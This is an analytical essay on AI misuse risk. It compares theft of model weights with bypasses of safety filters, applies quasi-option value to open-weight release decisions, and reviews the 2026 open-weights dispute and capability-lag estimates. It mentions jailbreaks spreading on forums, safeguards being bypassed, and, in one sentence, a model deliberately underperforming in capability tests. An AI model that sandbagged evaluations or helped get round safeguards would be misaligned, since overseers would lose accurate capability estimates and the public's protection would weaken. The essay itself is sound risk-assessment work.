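The harm per user is higher after a theft because the holder can retrain the model and ask about any subject, while a bypass may work only for some questions. The estimated risk from the secret theft is still smaller than the risk from the bypasses, because so few people have the copy. If the thief publishes it, the estimated risk from theft rises to about four times that from the bypasses.

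A jailbreak could easily do more harm than a theft of the weights. Someone might post a working jailbreak on a popular forum, where thousands of people could use it before the developer responded, while a thief might keep the stolen copy secret and only want to study it.

The total number of days also doesn't show whether they are consecutive. Suppose an attacker needs the model's help for 60 consecutive days. In the repair model, the chance that a bypass lasts that long is e^(−60/5), or about six in a million. Even with 31 bypasses, the chance that any lasts 60 days is only about 0.02%. By contrast, the chance that a thief gets the weights at least 60 days before the three years end is about 5.5%.

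An attacker who needs only an afternoon gains much less from theft, because nearly every bypass lasts long enough. A patient attacker might save what he learned and continue during the next bypass, which would make the 0.02% too low. The ranking therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as the number of exposed days. A risk model should have separate estimates for writing a single malicious program and for developing a weapon over several months.

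Losing monitoring also makes the risk harder to estimate, which the multiplication leaves out. During a bypass, the developer can see what people ask for and may learn which dangers are real. After a theft, it can't see what people ask the stolen copy, so its estimate of P(harm | lost) may stay poor even while the harm is happening.

### Failures that go unnoticed

The five-day repair time applies only if the developer notices the bypass, and someone who finds a reliable way past a filter has good reason to keep quiet about it. If 19 bypasses in 20 last five days and the other lasts 200 days, the average rises from 5 days to 14.75. The expected exposure over three years would rise from 155 days to about 358, and the rare, unnoticed bypasses would account for most of that time.

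A repairable failure can also have permanent results, for example if a user has saved instructions for a weapon. If each of the 31 bypasses in the example had a 1 in 500 chance of causing something irreversible, the chance of at least one such result would be about 6%, almost exactly the chance of theft. An assessor who gave extra weight only to sudden losses would miss half of the irreversible events in this example.

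A slow decline in security can also lead to theft. Employees may keep access to the weights after they change jobs, or a forgotten spare copy may stay on a badly protected server. The company could fix these weaknesses before the weights are lost, but each one raises λ. The theft may look sudden even though the company had years to prevent it.

Nuclear guidance, too, covers more than sudden accidents. The IAEA's list of sequences to consider for practical elimination includes a long-term loss of heat removal from the containment and the slow penetration of its concrete base by molten fuel. If designers can mitigate these by reasonable technical means, they must show that the mitigation is reliable. The guide also recommends regular tests and inspections to find maintenance mistakes that have left a safety system broken without anyone knowing.

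An AI developer could test its filters in the same way, by regularly sending them requests they should block. For a risk model, the speed of a failure matters less than how long it stays hidden, whether anyone can repair it once it's found, and what damage remains after the repair. Loss of the weights is unusual because detecting it early doesn't restore protection of the copy.

### What published risk models leave out

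Few researchers have tried to quantify the harm from AI misuse. One of the most detailed attempts is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI and its collaborators. It presents nine models of computer attacks, from simple email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

Each risk model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers broke each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They estimated the risk first without useful AI, then with AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the risk models. The researchers also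 used language models to imitate experts and cover more scenarios.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage, but the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This disagreement makes it harder to compare theft with publication, because the number of people with access is one of the main differences between them.

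None of the nine scenarios is the theft of an AI model's weights. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have "complete access" to the system's dangerous abilities, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by using an altered open-weight model. The cyber models therefore estimate what attackers would do with access, but not how likely they are to get it. This is a reasonable way to limit a large project, but the results are not estimates of P(harm) for a closed model with working safeguards.

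The cyber models could help estimate P(harm | lost), the probability of harm once the weights are lost. An assessor could multiply the extra damage expected under complete access by the chance of losing the weights, then add the damage expected while the developer still holds them. The assessor would need to adjust for the number of attackers, because the cyber models measure added risk as if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI. That may be a fair approximation after a capable model is published, but it would greatly overstate the added risk if one group stole the weights and kept them to itself.

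A companion paper on the general method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), considers Markov models, in which the chance of the next change depends only on the present state. Both time models above are Markov models. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such models can represent failure and repair explicitly, but object that they often have too many states and need rates that people rarely observe. They chose a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each arrow shows that one event affects the chance of another. Their network covers one year and doesn't represent changes within it.

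Their objection is sensible for an attack with dozens of steps. It is weaker for loss of the weights, which can be modelled with only two states, "held" and "lost", and the rate of moving from one to the other, although that rate is hard to estimate. The one-year limit is a bigger problem. In the worked example, theft causes less than four expected days of exposure in the first year, because most of the exposure from a theft comes later. A one-year model can still account for this if the assessor counts all the later harm from a theft in the year of the theft.

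Murray and colleagues' network can already represent a common cause as a "common parent", an event with arrows to several others. An assessor could add one for whether the developer still holds the weights and connect it to every safeguard. If the developer no longer holds them, all the safeguards tied to access fail together, while any safeguards trained into the model fail at whatever rate the assessor expects against a determined holder.

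The method paper discusses another common cause at more length. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, perhaps because they don't try hard enough or the model deliberately performs badly, and every estimate based on their tests would then be too low. The researchers expect this possibility to influence the result more than any other part of the network. Loss of the weights could have a similar influence on estimates that rely on safeguards.

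Theft may be missing from such models partly because of how researchers choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues favour kinds of attack that have often happened before, which would tend to exclude theft of a leading model's weights because it has little public history. They acknowledge that this preference could leave out new kinds of attack, but think the bias may be acceptable over 12 months. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

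Other published approaches that Murray and colleagues summarise start at different points:

- Luca Righetti and John Halstead estimate how much particular dangers would grow if AI gave people a stated amount of help. In one example, AI enables an extra 10% of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. An assessor would still need to work out whether that help came from a closed service or a lost copy.
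- Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Loss of the weights isn't a separate factor in this formula, so an assessor would have to allow for it when estimating the chance of misuse.
- Steve Barrett and colleagues combine evidence about attackers with evidence about safeguards, using the safeguards on an API as their example. A failure rate for those safeguards applies only to people who use the API.

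A developer could adapt any of these approaches by doing the calculation once for a model it still holds and once for a model it has lost. It should publish both results along with its estimate of P(lost), because a single combined figure would hide which of the three numbers had changed. A reader who distrusted the developer's estimated probability of theft could then replace it without redoing the rest.

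## Does irreversibility deserve weight beyond expected harm?

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In the invented three-year comparison, theft caused far fewer expected days of exposure than bypassed filters, but nobody could end the exposure from a theft once it began. Many people feel that a permanent loss should count for more than its expected harm. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for forests and other wild land. They found that irreversibility can change which decision is best, but that an expected-value calculation already reflects this if it includes what the decision-maker could learn and do later. Adding a separate penalty for irreversibility to such a calculation would count it twice.

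### The argument for waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that nobody can restore once someone has developed it. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Their argument carries over to a developer that could publish a model's weights now or later:

1. Nobody can undo publication, whereas a developer that keeps the weights can still publish them later.
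2. The developer doesn't yet know how much harm publication would do.
3. It will learn more about this before it has to decide again, and it can learn without publishing.
4. Some of what it might learn would change its decision.
5. Keeping the weights is therefore worth more than it would be if the developer expected to learn nothing, and a comparison that ignores learning is biased towards publishing at once.

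Under this argument, publishing at once is still right if the benefits are large enough. As Arrow and Fisher put it, irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The argument applies even to someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome.

### A two-period example

Suppose a developer must choose between open release and gated access for a finished model over two periods. In this invented example, open release brings benefits of 10 a period, but with probability 0.1 the model is dangerous and open release also causes harm of 60 a period. Under gated access, the developer keeps the weights and lets selected users reach the model through a controlled service. This brings benefits of only 3 a period, but it causes no harm, and the developer learns after one period whether the model is dangerous.

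| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, permanently | 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Gated access now, then decide | 3 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3 | 12.3 |
| Release now, if withdrawal were possible | 4 | 9.3 | 13.3 |

Releasing now brings a benefit of 10 per period minus an expected harm of 6, for a net of 4 per period and 8 over the two periods. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can do nothing about it in the second period.

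Waiting yields 3 in the first period. The developer then publishes the model if it is harmless, which yields 10, or keeps access restricted if it is dangerous, which yields 3. The expected value of these two outcomes is 9.3, so waiting is worth 12.3 in total.

If the developer could withdraw a release, open release would be worth 4 on average in the first period, before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. If open use reveals the danger as well as gated access does, the developer could then return a dangerous model to gated access, so the second period would again be worth 9.3. The total of 13.3 is slightly better than waiting, because gated access is worth only 3 in the first period.

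Being able to withdraw the release is therefore worth 13.3 − 8 = 5.3. All of that value comes from the dangerous case, which has a probability of 0.1. In that case, withdrawal makes the second period worth 3 instead of 10 − 60 = −50. This is a gain of 53, which contributes 0.1 × 53 = 5.3 to the expected value.

A developer that overlooked what it could learn during the first period would make the wrong decision. It would expect 7 from waiting (3 from gated access in the first period and 4 from release in the second) and 8 from publishing immediately, so it would publish. If it expected to learn nothing, publishing immediately would be the right choice whenever the probability of danger was below about 11.7%. If one gated period would reveal any danger, waiting would be better from about 6.2% upwards.

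The choice also depends on the estimate of harm. If the harm were 40 a period, releasing now would be worth 12, almost as much as waiting. If the harm were 30 a period, releasing now would be worth 14, and the developer should publish.

### What quasi-option value measures

Economists call the value of being able to act on later information quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the value of holding off when the decision-maker will learn, minus the value of holding off when it won't. In the example, both begin with the same gated period, so the difference lies entirely in the second:

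quasi-option value = E[max(*R*, *G*)] − max(E[*R*], E[*G*])

*R* is the value of releasing in the second period, and *G* is the value of keeping the model gated. E is the average over the harmless and dangerous cases, and max is the larger value. A developer that learns can choose the better option in each case, which gives 9.3. A developer that doesn't learn must make one choice for both cases, and the better choice gives 4. The quasi-option value is 9.3 − 4 = 5.3, which also equals 12.3 − 7.

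Quasi-option value can't be negative, because choosing separately in each case is never worse on average than making one choice for all of them. But a positive quasi-option value doesn't mean that waiting is best, since the net advantage of waiting can still be negative. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to correct another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused the two.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term differently, as the value of waiting minus the value of the best permanent commitment available now. In the example, committing to open release is worth 8 to the developer and committing to gated access is worth 6, so this definition gives 12.3 − 8 = 4.3. That is also the most the developer should be willing to give up for the chance to wait. The two definitions lead to the same decision, but their figures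 aren't interchangeable.

Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that a well-built analysis already includes quasi-option value, so it shouldn't be added as a separate benefit. Quasi-option value corrects for the common shortcut of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages and deciding as if nobody would ever learn more. An assessor who had correctly valued waiting at 12.3 and then added 5.3 for irreversibility would count the 5.3 twice.

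The correction for irreversibility may also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. For model weights, too, the estimates of benefit and harm may matter more than the option to wait.

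### When more information favours waiting

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proved that when a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information can turn a decision to act now into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Someone who takes the irreversible option can't use later information, so its expected value stays the same however much there is to learn. Better information can raise the expected value of the reversible option but can't lower it.

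Publishing a particular set of weights is close to all-or-nothing, so this simple case fits it well. Other choices are matters of degree, such as how large a model to publish or how strictly to filter its training text. Epstein found that the effect can go either way for such choices. In his model of someone dividing money between spending and saving, for example, the prospect of learning more doesn't always reduce spending now.

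The effect is also uncertain when harm builds up with use, as it does with greenhouse gases. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) describe a reason to wait and a reason to act early. If people expect science to improve, they can postpone costly prevention until they know whether they need it. But postponing it increases the risk they face later.

Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. If *v* is the benefit people get from consumption, prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″ and measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. Absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and measures how much they dislike risk. In a standard family of benefit functions, prudence at consumption *c* is (γ + 1)/*c* and absolute risk aversion is γ/*c*, so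 the condition holds only when γ is below one.

This result concerns a harmful stock rather than a single decision to publish. It would matter if each published model added to a growing set of tools for attackers and a government had to decide how many to allow. Expecting better science wouldn't then automatically justify stricter limits now. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concludes that the general advice to take precautions while waiting for knowledge has a weak economic basis, because effects like these can outweigh the value of flexibility.

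### Two meanings of irreversible harm

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. He thinks people who stress irreversibility usually mean one of two more useful ideas. The first is option value, which can justify an "irreversibility premium", meaning extra spending on precautions that keep choices open. The second is the loss of something different in kind from anything that could replace it, such as a species. Sunstein doesn't treat such things as infinitely valuable, and this second idea doesn't imply a premium of any particular size.

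Option value applies well to the publication of weights. The idea that irreplaceable losses deserve special treatment applies poorly to the loss of control itself, because copying a file destroys nothing unique. It does apply to some of the possible results, above all deaths. But a death caused by someone who got past a closed model's filters is just as irreplaceable as one caused by someone with a private copy, so any special treatment should not depend on how the harm came about.

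The size of a disaster is a reason for caution separate from its irreversibility. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), an earlier article by Sunstein, has one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. An assessor may also believe that one disaster killing a million people is worse than a million separate deaths, and so give large losses more weight before taking the average. The assessor should then give the same weight to an equally large disaster that started with a bypassed filter.

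Inaction can do permanent harm, so precaution can't mean avoiding every action that might do the same. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strongest versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A developer therefore has to ask what it would learn and what it would lose by waiting.

### How much does waiting teach?

In the example, the gated period always reveals the danger. Suppose instead that it reveals a danger only with probability *r*, and that the developer publishes if it finds nothing. Waiting is then worth 7 + 5.3*r*, which exceeds the 8 from immediate release only if *r* is above about 19%. Even a rather poor test can therefore justify a delay, but waiting without a real test only postpones the benefits.

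Developers can learn about misuse from closed services. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. Developers can also test a model without outside users by attacking it as a hostile person with its weights would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

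Some harms, though, may appear only after many people have used a technology for a while. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different conclusions largely because they are based on different assumptions about this.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful. If it does, each industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. Confidence in the technology rises as time passes without a disaster, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many industries use it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. It is often best to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because its potential for damage grows too.

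Irreversibility is the only reason to delay adoption in their model. An industry should adopt a technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. If the industry could always switch back, that loss would be zero, and it should adopt the technology as soon as doing so raised output.

Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his main version, people discover the harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He compares this with laboratory learning, where tests reveal the harm regardless of use. The table shows how each kind of learning affects early adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist here is a planner who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

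| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through wide use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Through laboratory tests | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

It may seem odd that a pessimist should adopt something irreversible sooner. Take a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 60 again, but make the chance of harm 18%, so that a single period of full adoption loses 0.8 on average. Never adopting is worth zero and teaches nothing, and full adoption for two periods loses 1.6. But suppose the planner adopts at half scale, which has a 50% chance of revealing any harm, and expands if none appears:

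- The first period loses 0.4 on average.
- With probability 0.82 there is no harm, and full adoption brings 10 in the second period, which adds 8.2.
- With probability 0.09 the harm appears. The planner is stuck at half scale and loses 25, which subtracts 2.25.
- With probability 0.09 the harm stays hidden. The planner expands and loses 50, which subtracts 4.5.

The total is 1.05, so a limited trial is better than either extreme, even though nobody can reverse it.

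Fisher and Hanemann had already granted that the case for waiting weakens when only the irreversible act can provide the information. An oil company can't find out whether a field is worth developing without drilling a well. They thought this was uncommon for environmental damage, which scientists can usually study without developing the land.

Gans's argument supports wide use of AI more clearly than it supports publishing weights. He notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months. ChatGPT was a closed service, which shows that a developer can learn from very wide use and still be able to withdraw the model. Publishing the weights also allows wide use, but the developer loses the monitoring that would help it notice harm. It also can't limit the scale of use, because anyone can download the file.

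Closed services can't show what people would do after retraining a model in private. Attack tests can show what is technically possible, but not how many people would try it. Publishing a weaker model first may give some indication, though that is also an irreversible step, if a smaller one.

### What does withholding cost?

In the example, the only loss from gated access is benefits of 7 in the first period. In reality, withholding the weights can also do lasting damage. Hospitals might remain open to attack because their staff couldn't use the model to find security flaws, or a few companies might become so dominant during the delay that nobody can compete with them later. If these lasting losses total more than 4.3, waiting is no longer the better choice.

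Closed models' safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards misclassified its analysis as an attack, CBS News reports. Giving verified defenders better access could reduce this problem without publishing model weights, but someone would have to verify the defenders, and small organisations may wait longest.

The harm from concentrated power is harder to estimate. Customers who depend on a closed model can suddenly lose access to it, as Anthropic's customers did when the American government ordered the company to restrict Fable 5. A company with a closed model much better than any other can also decide who benefits from it. It is unclear whether a delay of some months would make such power permanent. That power would matter less if other models, closed or open, were nearly as good, but publishing one more model would then also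 do less to spread power.

Developers don't bear all the consequences of releasing a model or waiting. Suppose the developer in the example receives all the benefits but suffers only a tenth of the harm. It would value immediate release at 18.8 and waiting at 12.4, and it would publish the model even after learning that it was dangerous. Gollier and Treich's *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003) explains why competition is unlikely to produce precautionary policies by itself. But because researchers and small firms receive many of the benefits of open weights, a company that earns its money from a closed service may also withhold a harmless model for too long.

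### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, led officials in Washington to consider restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose published list of signatories names more than 200 organisations. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

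| Point | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access and cost | Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights create rivals and spread the gains | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customer control | Organisations keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Irreversibility | Developers lose control after release, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse | Nobody can withdraw the weights, and guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply |
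| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Wide access may well help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Safety research | Many outsiders can find flaws and build safeguards | Openness doesn't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Concentration | A few closed models are single points of failure | Worries most about authoritarian governments with the strongest AI, whether or not the weights are open |
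| Distillation | Lawmakers should deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules | Agrees on targeted rules, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Policy | No ban, and no premature restrictions | No ban, but compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips for China |

The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both accept that nobody can reliably undo a release. Amodei adds that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would not reach the criminals and terrorists he worries about, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

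Amodei and the letter may disagree about defence partly because they address different dangers. In computer security, defenders gain a lot from a capable model because they can fix the flaws it finds. Amodei's example is biology, where he fears that a capable enough model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He offers this as a worry about future models rather than a finding. The letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, so even if it is right, it doesn't address the biological danger.

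The letter draws on the history of open-source software, in which many people could find and fix flaws. The comparison works for users who want the fix but badly for safeguards against misuse, because the person who would have to install the fix may be the one misusing the model. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 in a week and told the company. Even if Moonshot releases a safer version, anyone who already has Kimi 2.6 can keep using it.

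The signatories also say that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This is true, and a good reason to improve security and allow outside inspection, but it is a weaker reason to publish weights to prevent harm from a breach, because publication gives everyone what the thief would have taken. Amodei doesn't really answer the concern about single points of failure. In his reply, he discusses the power of governments but says little about the power of companies like his own.

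The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but once open weights have demonstrably done harm, it is too late to act on that model. Compulsory testing better fits the argument for waiting, because it provides information while the developer can still use it. Testing can show what a model is able to do, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it across society. A test that can't stop a release also has no quasi-option value, because its result can't change the decision.

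Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and Hugging Face, which also signed, hosts the downloads. Meta and Mistral publish weights, and many of the smaller signatories build products on other people's models and want those models to be cheap. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, so their support partly goes against their interest, but both also publish open ones. The two companies did not sign at first but joined within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

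Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives threaten that business. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business model. Amodei admits that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The measures he does support, such as keeping chips from China and stopping large-scale distillation, would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that people can misuse the principle for protectionism, so the suspicion is fair. But it applies to both sides, and their interests don't determine whether their claims about viruses or software flaws are true.

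### Nobody chooses the moment of a theft

Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to someone who can choose between acting now and acting later. A developer considering publication can wait for more tests, but the victim of a theft can't postpone it, so the theft itself has no quasi-option value.

The argument does apply to the developer's earlier choices, such as whether to train a dangerous model before its security is good enough, how many copies to store and where, and whether to keep a model it no longer needs. Most of these choices are reversible until someone steals the weights. The developer can delete a spare copy, for example, but deleting it after a theft no longer helps.

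Theft also makes waiting less safe than it looked in the two-period example. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing the gated weights at the start of each period, and a stolen copy of a dangerous model does as much harm as an open release. The gate then no longer reduces the harm to zero, and the value of waiting falls from 12.3 to about 11.9, which is still well above 8.

Learning can help here as well, because the developer can delete the weights if the first period reveals that the model is dangerous. Keeping a dangerous model for the second period brings benefits of 3 and, with a chance *s* of theft, an expected harm of 60*s*. If the chance of theft is above 5%, the developer does better to delete the weights than to keep them behind the gate. A developer that has kept its data and methods can train a similar model again, at great expense, once it can protect the weights better.

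The argument for waiting to publish a model's weights assumes that they stay secret in the meantime, so a developer that relies on it should also show how it will protect them. If it can't protect them, it may be wrong to keep the weights at all, even if it is right not to publish them.

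## How much does one loss add if similar open models soon follow?

In the two-period example, waiting beat immediate release partly because nobody else was going to publish an equally capable model. If a competitor is about to publish one, attackers will soon have a similar tool whether or not the developer's model is released or stolen. The marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release or theft adds to what existing models and other tools already pose, can therefore be small even when the loss is permanent.

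### Working out marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate into six steps. An assessor who wanted to know how much an open-weight model adds to email fraud would:

1. Describe the threat, including who would commit the fraud, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this fraud happens already, and with which tools.
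3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Estimate what the model adds. If filters catch fraudulent emails no matter who or what wrote them, it may add little.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps by using the model themselves.
6. State the assumptions and the main uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They conclude only that those studies hadn't shown that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong.

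Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. In the first, attackers use open models to find flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that anyone had succeeded with an open model. The second case was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but someone could now train an open image model on one particular person and share the result with people who had no skill. Here Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and no good defence. An older tool is therefore a fair baseline only if it is about as easy to use.

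The finding on software flaws describes early 2024. It rested on two stated assumptions that are now in doubt: that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improving models wouldn't much change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method also covers only threats somebody has thought of. This is a bigger gap for published weights than for a closed service, because the file will still be available when someone discovers a new way to misuse it.

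### Kimi K3 and an imagined theft

Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose near-frontier performance set off the July 2026 dispute over open weights, is a good test of the method, because two governments tested it before its weights came out. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

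One test, ExploitBench, gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most serious result is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never produced such an exploit, while the strongest models produced one for 20 of the flaws on average. The other test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

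The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the leading models. This doesn't show that publishing it added little risk, because they tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary attackers can't do. A better baseline is the best model attackers could already download, GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. When GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

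The table applies the six steps to the release of Kimi K3 and to an imagined theft of one of the strongest American models just afterwards.

| Step | Publication of Kimi K3 | Theft of a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals attack poorly defended companies | A state attacks well-defended targets |
| Existing tools | GLM-5.2, ordinary hacking tools, closed services with safeguards | The same, plus Kimi K3 and the state's own experts |
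| Existing defences | Software updates, network monitoring | The same, usually better run |
| Added ability | From step 11 to step 17 of the network attack | From step 17 to step 28.5, and from 0 to about 20 full exploits |
| New defences | Defenders can download the model too | Defenders may not know about the theft |
| Main uncertainty | How the model does against a network that fights back | How much the model adds to what the experts can do |

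The results without safeguards apply to the theft, because the thief's copy would also run without the developer's filters. The theft adds more raw ability than the publication did, but to one group that was already capable.

These numbers are rough. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the attacks, so someone with the weights had little to remove before using the model for cyberattacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot then published the weights.

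Kimi K3's size limits who can use a private copy. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 chips of the kind that can hold gpt-oss-120b. A criminal group could rent those chips, but few individuals would. The marginal risk from people working alone may therefore be smaller than the test scores suggest until someone makes an equally good smaller model.

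### How far behind are open models?

If open models reliably match closed ones after a few months, the theft or release of a closed model's weights puts its abilities in uncontrolled hands only a few months earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best models overall since January. It combines many test results into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

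"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger still, according to Epoch AI, because closed developers don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

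The UK institute AISI published its own estimate for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. It then compared their release dates with those of closed models that had performed about equally well. The headline estimate was a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further on the main network test, where it scored below a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best available even then.

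Two other groups have published estimates for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports one from Lyptus Research, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer one for GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, from many tests | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
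| AISI, July 2026 | Long network attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but none is a forecast of how long the next dangerous ability will remain exclusive to closed models. Lags differ even within cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software flaws, Axios reports, but it scored lower than both on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack.

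The lag between closed and open models is also a poor guide to sudden jumps. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those gains.

AISI also says its results can't be extended beyond hacking, and none of these groups measured a lag for biology. That lag may sometimes be very small. Zhang notes that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, the leading open models did about as well as OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory work. An assessor who assumed a four-month lead would have overestimated the gap in the ability that worries people most.

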